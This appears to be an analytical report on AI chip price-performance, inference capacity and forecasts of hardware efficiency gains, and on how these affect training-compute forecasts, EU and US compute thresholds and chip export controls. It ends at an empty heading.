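Epoch AI measures the price-performance of the AI chips sold each quarter. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits per operation, adds up the results for all chips sold, and divides by total spending in constant 2025 dollars. A chip that runs twice as fast by using numbers half as wide therefore shows no improvement. The measure rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, so this trend does not depend on ever narrower formats.

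Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The three years of data cover only one major generation change at NVIDIA, so they are a weak basis for projecting an annual rate.

A longer comparison gives the same rate. NVIDIA's GB300 has about 200 times the bit-adjusted performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years. However, Epoch AI's figures imply that the P100 reached about 19 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, while Volta's tensor cores reached 125 a year later. If Volta cost about the same as the P100, that step alone multiplied cost-effectiveness by 6.6, and the rest of the gain comes to about 21 percent a year.

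Not all of the recent increase comes from co-design. This table compares each chip with an H100 at its 2025 price, using Epoch AI's prices.

| Chip | Bit-adjusted peak | Price implied by Epoch AI's data | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.33 |

The GB200 offers more performance per dollar than the H100 mainly because NVIDIA charges less per transistor for it. Performance per transistor hardly changed. The GB300 then improved performance per dollar by another 32 percent, but only in FP4. FP8 and BF16 did not speed up and the chip costs more, so a laboratory that trains in either format would get about 12 percent less peak throughput per dollar than with the GB200.

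Profit margins affect the average too. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar in this data, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. Epoch AI prices both at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its own margin. If spending shifted from NVIDIA to these chips, average price-performance would rise without any technical progress.

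The next test of the trend will be Rubin, which has 2.3 times the GB300's peak FP4 throughput. If it replaces the GB300 after 18 months, it must cost less than about 1.3 times as much for throughput per dollar to keep growing by 49 percent a year.

### Inference capacity

Peak throughput leaves out memory and communication, which set the speed of most inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that includes both. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) uses this index to compare the total capacity of all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while peak eight-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold.

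The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Under these assumptions, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s (the version of the H100 with more memory), although its peak FP8 throughput is only 2.5 times that of one H200.

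The size of the scale-up domain helps explain the difference. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights do not fit in the 1.13 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s.

| System | GPUs | Total memory, TB | Share used by weights | Memory left for caches, GB per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two H200 servers | 16 | 2.3 | 62% | 54 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20.7 | 7% | 268 |

Each GB300 has twice the memory of an H200 but five times as much room for users' caches, because 72 GPUs share one copy of the weights. An operator could get a similar benefit by spreading the model over more H200 servers, but the GPUs would then communicate over the slower scale-out network.

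Co-design accounts for at most part of the gap between 4.6 and 2.6. Some of the gap comes from extra memory, which buyers pay for, and some from four-bit support, which a comparison in eight-bit operations leaves out. At the prices in the table above, eight times the capacity per GPU would still be about 4.9 times the capacity per dollar, more than twice the gain in bit-adjusted peak throughput.

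These capacities are modeled, and real systems can fall short of them. Epoch AI measured about half the predicted throughput when it checked the GB300 on Kimi K3. If the H200 performed as predicted, the GB300's advantage would fall from eightfold to fourfold per GPU, and to about 2.5-fold per dollar. If both chips fell short by the same proportion, the comparison would not change. The index also does not account for how mature each chip's software is.

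Epoch AI expects growth to slow. It estimates that Rubin has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, slightly less than the 2.4-fold rise in memory bandwidth. Rubin's racks still have 72 GPUs, so they don't repeat the gain from moving from eight GPUs to 72. Announced systems with 144 or 576 GPUs would add less for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights already take up little of a rack's memory.

NVIDIA reports much larger gains. On AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis, NVIDIA says a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. IT-Online reports NVIDIA's claim of up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Both figures are maximums that depend on the required response speed. As that requirement approaches the older system's top speed, the older system can serve fewer users, and the ratio can grow without limit. Operators that can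 accept slower responses should expect a smaller gain.

### The falling price of a given capability

The price of AI performance falls much faster than the price of computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Epoch AI tracked the cost per question for models that score at least 81.25 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A single test may exaggerate the trend if laboratories train small models to do well on that kind of question.

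If chip price-performance contributes 49 percent a year, everything else contributes a factor of 8.7, and chips account for about a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT found a similar pattern in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They estimated that the price of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers account for the rest.

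Such a split can count gains from co-design as software gains. A mixture of experts or a compressed cache counts as an algorithm, but researchers develop both with the limits of particular chips in mind. Chip prices also don't reflect improvements in utilization. Hardware's small share therefore doesn't mean that co-design contributed little, and nobody has measured co-design's share directly.

### AI systems as chip and software engineers

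AI systems might find new gains faster than human engineers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses language models to write and improve programs, sped up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini's training by 23 percent. This cut training time by 1 percent, which implies that the multiplication had taken up about 5 percent of the total. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but together they amount to a few weeks of progress at 49 percent a year.

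On the benchmark InferenceBench, agents did worse than a simple search over parameters. Such a search takes little compute and is hard to beat when the problem is to choose good values for a known set of options. Agents are more useful when the task requires writing a new program or changing the network itself.

Laboratories are using agents far more than before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. That figure measures the use of agents, not how much faster the resulting software runs.

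Cheaper engineering would mainly raise the economic limit on utilization, the point where further tuning costs more than it saves. If agents can tune a training run for less than human programmers, it becomes worthwhile to push utilization higher. Agents could also adapt software to a new chip in weeks instead of years, so buyers would get the full benefit for more of the chip's life. Neither change would increase memory bandwidth or lower the energy needed to move a bit. Agents could therefore bring a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless they also find better networks or new kinds of hardware.

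## Forecasts of the total remaining gain

Published forecasts of efficiency gains in AI hardware range from less than tenfold to more than a millionfold. They differ in what they include, and some are targets or upper bounds rather than predictions.

### Predictions and targets

Chen and colleagues define success in ten years as a 1,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and inference. They predict a 100-fold gain within five years with high confidence, and a 1,000-fold gain within six to ten years with moderate confidence. They measure efficiency in intelligence per joule, so a smaller model that does the same job counts as much as a better chip. The paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation sponsored, and its 30 authors ask governments to fund co-design research, which gives them some reason to aim high.

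The US Department of Energy has a slower target that covers only microelectronics. In its roadmap, the department aims for 100-fold better energy efficiency in one decade and 1,000-fold in two, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026).

AMD aims to make its racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024. StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024* reports an estimated fourfold gain by mid-2026, compared with a planned threefold gain, although AMD used modeled estimates where it lacked final performance data. According to AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, the 2030 goal is almost three times the industry trend from 2018 to 2025, which implies a trend of about sevenfold in six years. The goal requires slower improvement than AMD's previous one, a 30-fold gain in five years for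 AI and supercomputing servers. AMD (2025) reports that it reached 38-fold.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The forecast uses a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, in which transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress. It assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometers and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors.

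Rubin already reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which leaves at most an eightfold gain. But the model excludes tensor cores, where most of the co-design took place. In FP4, Rubin's tensor cores are about 270 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit units.

### Upper bounds

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates that chips could improve roughly 100-fold within current technology and roughly a millionfold near Landauer's limit. Forethought calls it a rough research note, and the estimates leave out cost, regulation and other human constraints.

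The lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate of 200-fold, rounded, which matches the CMOS bound of Ho and colleagues. For the higher figure, Forethought assumes that an eight-bit operation erases about 10 bits. Under Landauer's principle, chips could then perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times Forethought's figure of 10¹³ for current chips.

Ho and colleagues measured their 200-fold gap from a different baseline, the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Their bound for eight-bit operations is only 120 times higher than Forethought's baseline of 10¹³. Assuming ten erasures per operation is also optimistic, because a minimal eight-bit multiplier would switch about 120 transistors under the scaling rule that Ho and colleagues use. If each switch released the Landauer minimum, the gap would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5.5.

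### Vendors' claims

NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers up to four times Blackwell's training performance and up to ten times its inference performance per watt. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported the tenfold gain from tests on a pre-production rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that the comparison is with a GB200 running software from 2025. Against a GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball had not independently verified CoreWeave's data.

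NVIDIA has since claimed a much larger gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on recorded coding sessions, though SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* (Asianet Newsable) reports that SemiAnalysis later estimated Rubin would earn 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 setup. SemiAnalysis also put Rubin's throughput per dollar at up to 67 times the GB300's at 170 tokens per second, presumably because the GB300 can barely reach that speed.

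AMD claims its MI500, due in 2027, will be up to 1,000 times as fast as the MI300X of 2023. The company does not define the comparison precisely, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X*.

### Yearly rates

| Forecast | Kind | Baseline | Gain | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, intelligence per joule | Prediction | 2026 | 100× | 5 years | 2.5× |
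| Chen and colleagues, intelligence per joule | Goal and prediction | 2026 | 1,000× | 10 years | 2.0× |
| Department of Energy, microelectronics | Target | Date of roadmap | 100× | 10 years | 1.6× |
| Department of Energy, microelectronics | Target | Date of roadmap | 1,000× | 20 years | 1.4× |
| AMD, energy efficiency of racks | Target | 2024 | 20× | 6 years | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit peak | Prediction | Rubin, 2026 | Up to 8× | To about 2033 | Up to 1.3× |
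| Forethought, current technology | Upper bound | Current chips | About 200× | No date | – |
| Forethought, Landauer's limit | Upper bound | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | 3,000,000× | No date | – |
| NVIDIA, inference per watt | Product claim | Blackwell, 2024 | Up to 10× | 2 years | 3.2× |
| AMD, MI500 | Product claim | MI300X, 2023 | Up to 1,000× | 4 years | 5.6× |

Measured hardware trends are mostly slower than these targets require. Ho and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of 32-bit operations GPUs perform per joule doubles about every 2.7 years, or grows 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Price-performance has risen about 1.5-fold a year.

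From the H100 server of 2022 to the Rubin server of 2026, peak throughput per kilowatt grew by a factor of 1.2 a year in BF16 and 1.4 a year in FP8. A 1,000-fold gain in ten years requires doubling every year, and only laboratories that also moved from BF16 to FP4 achieved that rate. That move cut the number of bits from 16 to 4, and another fourfold cut would leave one-bit arithmetic.

### How the 1,000-fold gain divides

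Chen and colleagues suggest one path to their goal that combines a gain of about 10-fold from algorithms and models, 20-fold from silicon and how well it is used, and fivefold from system-level efficiency. Algorithms and models therefore supply a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The other two factors multiply to a 100-fold gain, which is what the Department of Energy wants from microelectronics in ten years.

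Higher utilization would have to supply much of that factor of 100. Chen and colleagues put utilization in real deployments at 5 to 20 percent and want at least 60 percent, which is 3 to 12 times higher. Large training runs already reach 20 to 50 percent, so they have less to gain, especially in energy, since idle chips still draw power.

Better cooling cannot supply much of the fivefold system gain either. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* says that a data center draws 1.25 times the power of its computing equipment with Blackwell and 1.1 times with Rubin. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save less than 10 percent of the data center's power.

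The plan's forecast seems low for models and high for hardware. A tenfold gain from models in ten years is only 1.26-fold a year, while better algorithms account for about threefold a year in the MIT estimate of falling prices. At that rate, models would reach the tenfold gain in about two years.

Forethought also expects software to improve training efficiency by about 12 orders of magnitude, far more than it expects from chips. It reached this figure partly by assuming that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times its estimate for a human lifetime of learning. If GPT-6 Astra needed only about 10²⁷ FLOP, the software estimate falls to about 10 orders of magnitude.

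### A combined estimate

Unlike these forecasts, the estimate below combines separate limits on precision, utilization, memory and communication. It is an original calculation for this report, and several of its ranges are judgments. It holds the model, the manufacturing process and the power budget fixed.

The training baseline is DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on GB200s, at 21 percent utilization. The decode baseline is a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 to 870 users with contexts of 8,500 tokens.

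| Source of gain | Training: low / middle / high | Decode: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 / 1.4 / 1.7 | 1 / 1.4 / 1.8 |
| Utilization | 1.3 / 2 / 2.9 | 1.3 / 2 / 2.7 |
| Memory | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Communication | 1.05 / 1.3 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 2 / 10 |
| **Total, overlaps ignored** | **1.4 / 7 / 47** | **1.4 / 11 / 240** |
| **Total, overlaps removed** | **1.3 / 2.3 / 3.9** | **1.2 / 2.8 / 10** |

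For training, the middle and high estimates of the precision factor are the speedups of four-bit linear layers when the sensitive layers stay in BF16 or FP8. The low estimate is based on the assumption that the loss of accuracy cancels the gain.

The middle factor for decode comes from a new feature of Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Rubin can store each weight as a three-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights. Including the table, this takes 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 in NVFP4. They caution that the format isn't automatically more accurate than four-bit formats. The high factor assumes two-bit weights with no loss of quality, and both factors assume that the key-value cache shrinks as much as the weights.

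The high utilization factor for training is based on runs reaching the 60 percent utilization that Chen and colleagues want. For decode, the three factors correspond to using 40, 60 and 80 percent of peak memory bandwidth instead of 30 percent.

The memory factors are based on Ma and Patterson's estimate that processors near memory could deliver two to five times the standard bandwidth per watt. An older baseline, such as the one Patel and Singh use, would suggest more room for improvement. Their figures for 45-nanometer-era chips work out to 20 to 40 picojoules per bit read from memory, while HBM4 needs about 3.

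In training, the low factor is 1.05 because NVIDIA's software already hides nearly all communication. The high factor follows from Lightmatter's figures if communication disappears from the forward pass. In decode, the factors apply to the fixed delay in each step. The high factor is the tenfold cut that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated, though a twofold cut looks attainable. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell's links have several times the latency of Google's and Amazon's.

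### Why the factors do not multiply

In training, faster memory and links help mainly by raising utilization, the share of time the arithmetic units are busy. Multiplying all three factors therefore counts the same waiting time more than once. Faster arithmetic also lowers utilization, by Amdahl's law, because it doesn't shorten the waiting.

Matrix work takes about 22 of every 100 seconds in the baseline run. Doubling utilization means finishing the run in 50 seconds, so the other 78 seconds of work must shrink to 28. Four-bit arithmetic then cuts the matrix work from 22 seconds to 16, which brings the total to 44 seconds and makes the run 2.3 times as fast as the baseline. The gain is smaller than the 2.8 obtained by multiplying 2 by 1.4, because four-bit arithmetic speeds up only the matrix work. In the high case, everything except matrix work must become six times as fast, which would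 probably require both better memory and faster links.

In decode, the gains from lower precision and faster memory multiply at first, because smaller weights and higher bandwidth both shorten the time spent reading memory. The rack reads 731 gigabytes per step, which takes 4.2 milliseconds at 30 percent of peak bandwidth, and the fixed delay adds about 5 milliseconds.

| Decode step | Reading or arithmetic, ms | Fixed delay, ms | Total, ms | Gain |
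|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Low | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 |

In the middle case, reading becomes 5.6 times as fast, but the delay only halves and soon accounts for most of the time. In the high case, reading would take less than 0.2 milliseconds but the arithmetic would take 0.4, so more bandwidth would no longer help. If the rack also had to process an 8,000-token prompt for every 1,000 tokens of output, arithmetic would limit the gain to about fivefold.

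### Adding better manufacturing

Manufacturing progress would come on top of these gains. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap implies only a 1.7-fold reduction in wire energy by 2037. Dally's threefold gain in twelve years suggests about 2.5-fold in ten years. A high estimate is fivefold, which assumes that the recent growth in BF16 throughput per kilowatt continues. Most of that growth probably came from manufacturing.

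| Gain over about ten years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing alone | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Training, with co-design | 2.2 | 5.7 | 19 |
| Decode, with co-design | 2 | 7 | 51 |

These totals assume that manufacturing speeds up every part of the system equally. Memory and links usually improve more slowly than arithmetic, so the true totals would probably be lower.

The middle case is a gain of about 1.2-fold a year, slower than the recent growth in FP8 throughput per kilowatt. Even the high case is below the 100-fold gain that Chen and colleagues expect from silicon and systems. To reach 1,000-fold in the middle case, models would have to become about 175 times as efficient in training and 140 times as efficient in decode. That would take less than five years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and reduced energy use as fast as they reduced prices. The 1,000-fold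 goal is therefore plausible for a fixed level of capability, but most of the gain would have to come from more efficient models.

The hardware estimate could be too low because it includes only techniques whose limits engineers can already estimate. Epoch AI's projection left out tensor cores even though they were already on sale, and untried techniques are even harder to include. Computing inside memory, for example, could ease both bandwidth and delay limits if engineers solved its problems with noise and programming.

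## Consequences for compute forecasts and legal thresholds

Forecasters estimate the size of future training runs by multiplying four quantities:

training compute = chip spending × price-performance × utilization × running time

For example, $1 billion buys about 24,000 GB300s at roughly $42,000 each, a price inferred from Epoch AI's data. In FP8, at the 25 percent utilization NVIDIA reached with DeepSeek-V3, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The price covers only the chip modules, not servers, buildings or electricity.

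The formula leaves out capability per operation, which forecasters usually treat separately as algorithmic progress. They can therefore count the same gain twice, for instance by crediting the gain from a mixture of experts to both better hardware and better algorithms.

### What slower chip progress would change

Suppose price-performance grows by 20 percent a year instead of the recent 49 percent. After five years, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much computing power instead of 7.3 times as much, so the same budget pays for a training run about a third as large. But training compute has grown fivefold a year, and at that pace a factor of three is only about eight months of growth. The statistical uncertainty in the 49 percent trend matters almost as much, since the ends of its confidence interval, 36 and 66 percent a year, lead to results about seven months apart.

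Chip efficiency has such a small effect because most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. Price-performance therefore contributes only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

If spending slows, chip efficiency matters much more. The table shows how long training compute would take to grow 100-fold at constant utilization.

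| Growth in spending per run | Price-performance up 49% a year | Price-performance up 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| None | 11.5 years | 25 years |

The first row cannot last long. At 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years.

Electricity could also become the limit, in which case operations per joule would matter more than operations per dollar. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. Combined with better chips, that suggests about four times the computing power. The chips therefore contribute a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and computing power would grow only by that factor if the electricity supply stopped expanding.

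The last section's middle estimate for a fixed power budget was a 5.7-fold gain in training over ten years. At the recent pace, training compute grows that much in 13 months. Even the high estimate, a 19-fold gain, equals only 22 months of growth at that pace.

### How the AI 2027 forecast treats efficiency

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Chip production contributes a factor of 1.65 a year, and chip efficiency, measured per unit of chip area, contributes a factor of 1.35. The leading company's share of the stock also grows, so its computing power increases 3.4-fold a year. Dean assumes that price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year, slightly less than the measured trend.

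Dean's forecast of Rubin's efficiency was too high for a laboratory that trains in BF16 and too low for one that trains in FP8. He expected Rubin to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the H100's speed. He attributed a factor of 2.4 to larger chip area, which left a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. NVIDIA lists 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, which implies a gain of about 1.2-fold a year after the same adjustment for area. In FP8, Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100, and the same adjustment gives about 1.5-fold a year.

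Dean keeps utilization constant, at 30 percent in one calculation and 40 percent in another. Using 40 percent instead of 30 raises the result by a third, nearly as much as a year of assumed progress in chip efficiency. If faster arithmetic continues to lower utilization, a constant value will also make later runs look larger than they are.

The forecast was probably much further off on the size of training runs. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by February 2026, while the available estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is just under 10²⁷. The Astra figure is uncertain, but chip efficiency explains little of a fourfold gap, because the difference between 1.2-fold and 1.35-fold annual growth is only about 20 percent over 18 months.

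Forecasts also need to state the number format they assume. Dean describes one projected level of training compute as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁸ at FP8 precision. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which format it uses.

### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and developers can contest the classification of models above it. Enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the act that summer but, according to the National Law Review, not the rules for general-purpose models.

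California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a four-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's law refers to "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't weight them by precision.

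The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally considers a model that produces language, images or video to be general-purpose. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data.

### What developers have to count

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware they used:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak throughput × utilization

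Developers can also count the operations in the network itself, which come to about six per weight per token for many dense language models. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment.

Estimates from the hardware method can easily fall outside that margin. If a developer multiplied a GB200's FP4 peak by a utilization measured against its BF16 peak, the result would be four times the correct figure. The Commission's examples assume 50 percent utilization. A developer who used that figure for a run that reached 21 percent would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 2.4.

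The count for the 10²⁵ threshold covers more than the main training run.

| Counts toward the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
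| Any other computation that directly updates the weights | Training reward models, failed experiments, and recomputation to save memory |

The rule on discarded samples could greatly increase the computation that laboratories must report for reinforcement learning. If the Commission treats attempts as synthetic data, a laboratory that trains on one attempt in ten would have to report more than four times the computation it used for training alone. Because recomputation is excluded, the hardware formula should use MFU, which ignores repeated work, rather than the share of time the chips are busy.

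Distillation creates a larger gap. A company can train a very large model, train a small one to imitate it, and leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total. It must still count the operations the large model performs to generate private training data.

### Why export controls count differently

US export controls regulate chips rather than models, and their measure, total processing performance (TPP), accounts for precision. TPP is a chip's peak TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits per operation. Epoch AI's price-performance figures also use TPP.

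In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on chip exports to China and Macau. Under the new rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the applicant meets certain conditions (BIS 2026). Previously, it reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips.

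| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 4,800 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 19,200 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The GB200 has the same TPP in all three formats, so quoting its speed in a narrower format does not make it look more powerful. But TPP does not measure the benefit of narrower formats to laboratories that can use them. A chip just under the limit could reach about 1,300 TFLOP/s in BF16 or 5,250 in FP4. A manufacturer could therefore design an FP4 chip with more than twice the H200's FP8 speed and still qualify, if the chip also stayed below the bandwidth limit.

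The bandwidth limit restricts decode speed. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market under earlier controls, shows why total processing performance (TPP) alone is not enough. By Epoch AI's figures, the H20 offered about a third of the H100's TPP per dollar, yet buyers spent about $18 billion on it between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They had few legal alternatives, but the H20 also had fast memory, which TPP does not measure.

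### Cheaper operations bring more developers over the threshold

The EU threshold is a fixed number of operations, so training a model that reaches it gets cheaper as chips improve. The table shows what 10²⁵ FLOP requires on different chips.

| Chip and format | Utilization | Chip-hours | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 40% | 7.0 million | 3,250 |
| GB200, FP8 | 21% | 2.6 million | 1,220 |
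| Rubin, BF16 | 40% | 1.7 million | 800 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 11% | 1.4 million | 670 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 20% | 0.4 million | 180 |

The number of chip-hours falls about 18-fold from the first row to the last. Rubin's faster BF16 arithmetic reduces it by a factor of 4 and the move to FP4 by a factor of almost 9, while lower utilization raises it by a factor of 2. The 20 percent utilization in the last row is an assumption, probably an optimistic one given the estimate of 11 percent for a mixture of experts in FP8. At 10 percent, the run would need 0.8 million chip-hours.

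At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour, the H100 run would cost about $25 million. If renting a Rubin cost five times as much per hour, the FP4 run would cost about $7 million. Many universities and mid-sized companies could then afford to train a model that the AI Act presumes to be among the most capable.

Better utilization, memory and optical links also reduce the time and money a run takes, but they don't change its number of operations.

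### Lower precision slightly inflates the count

Training a given network on a given number of tokens takes the same number of operations in any format, but a four-bit run may need a larger network or more tokens to match the quality of a higher-precision run. Earlier estimates put the extra operations at about 13 percent for the smallest loss gap in NVIDIA's tests and 66 percent for the Quartet method on small models. A developer who needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 would then need 0.9 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ in FP4, which could push an equally capable model over the EU threshold.

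Weighting operations by their number of bits, as export controls do, would create a bigger error in the opposite direction. Each FP4 operation would count as a quarter of a BF16 operation, although by these estimates it does 60 to 88 percent as much useful work. Developers could cut their official total by more than half by switching from BF16 to FP4. Counting all operations equally is therefore the better rule for training thresholds, at least down to four bits.

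### Efficient networks can stay below the threshold

Only the active weights of a mixture-of-experts model add to the count. The table shows how much this matters for three large models from 2026. It assumes six operations per weight per token and covers only the main training run.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | FLOP | FLOP if all weights were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
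| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

All three main runs fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, while dense models of the same size would exceed it. Attention, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to these totals and could take Nemotron 3 Ultra over the threshold.

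Efficient inference can also make a model more capable without raising its training compute. A reasoning model answers hard questions better when it generates more text before responding, and more efficient decoding makes longer reasoning practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives this as one reason the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened. Synthetic data and frequent model updates weaken it further.

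### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

There is no exact count of models above the EU threshold, because developers rarely publish their training compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028.

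Judging by these numbers, cheaper operations and larger budgets are bringing models over the threshold faster than efficient networks are keeping them under it. Slower progress in price-performance would lower the forecast, but the number of models over the threshold would keep growing as long as budgets did.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Erben and colleagues give four reasons to use training compute. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, which concentrates regulation on companies with the most resources. They acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure but consider it the best one available before a model's release.

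Co-design weakens the last two reasons. A threshold that a developer can reach for a few million dollars no longer singles out the richest companies. Compliance also becomes harder to check. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters to find undeclared training runs. A regulator might notice 3,250 H100s running for three months, but 180 Rubins would fit in three racks and look like an ordinary cloud customer's hardware. Whistleblowers would then become more important, as would comparing a developer's hardware records with its count of operations.

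Critics call the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP outdated because it dates from 2023. Algorithms have improved since then, so a model trained with that much compute today is more capable than one trained with it in 2023. This is a reason to lower the threshold if the law should cover every model above some dangerous level of capability, but the threshold needs to rise if the law should cover only the most advanced models.

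### Raising or lowering the threshold each year

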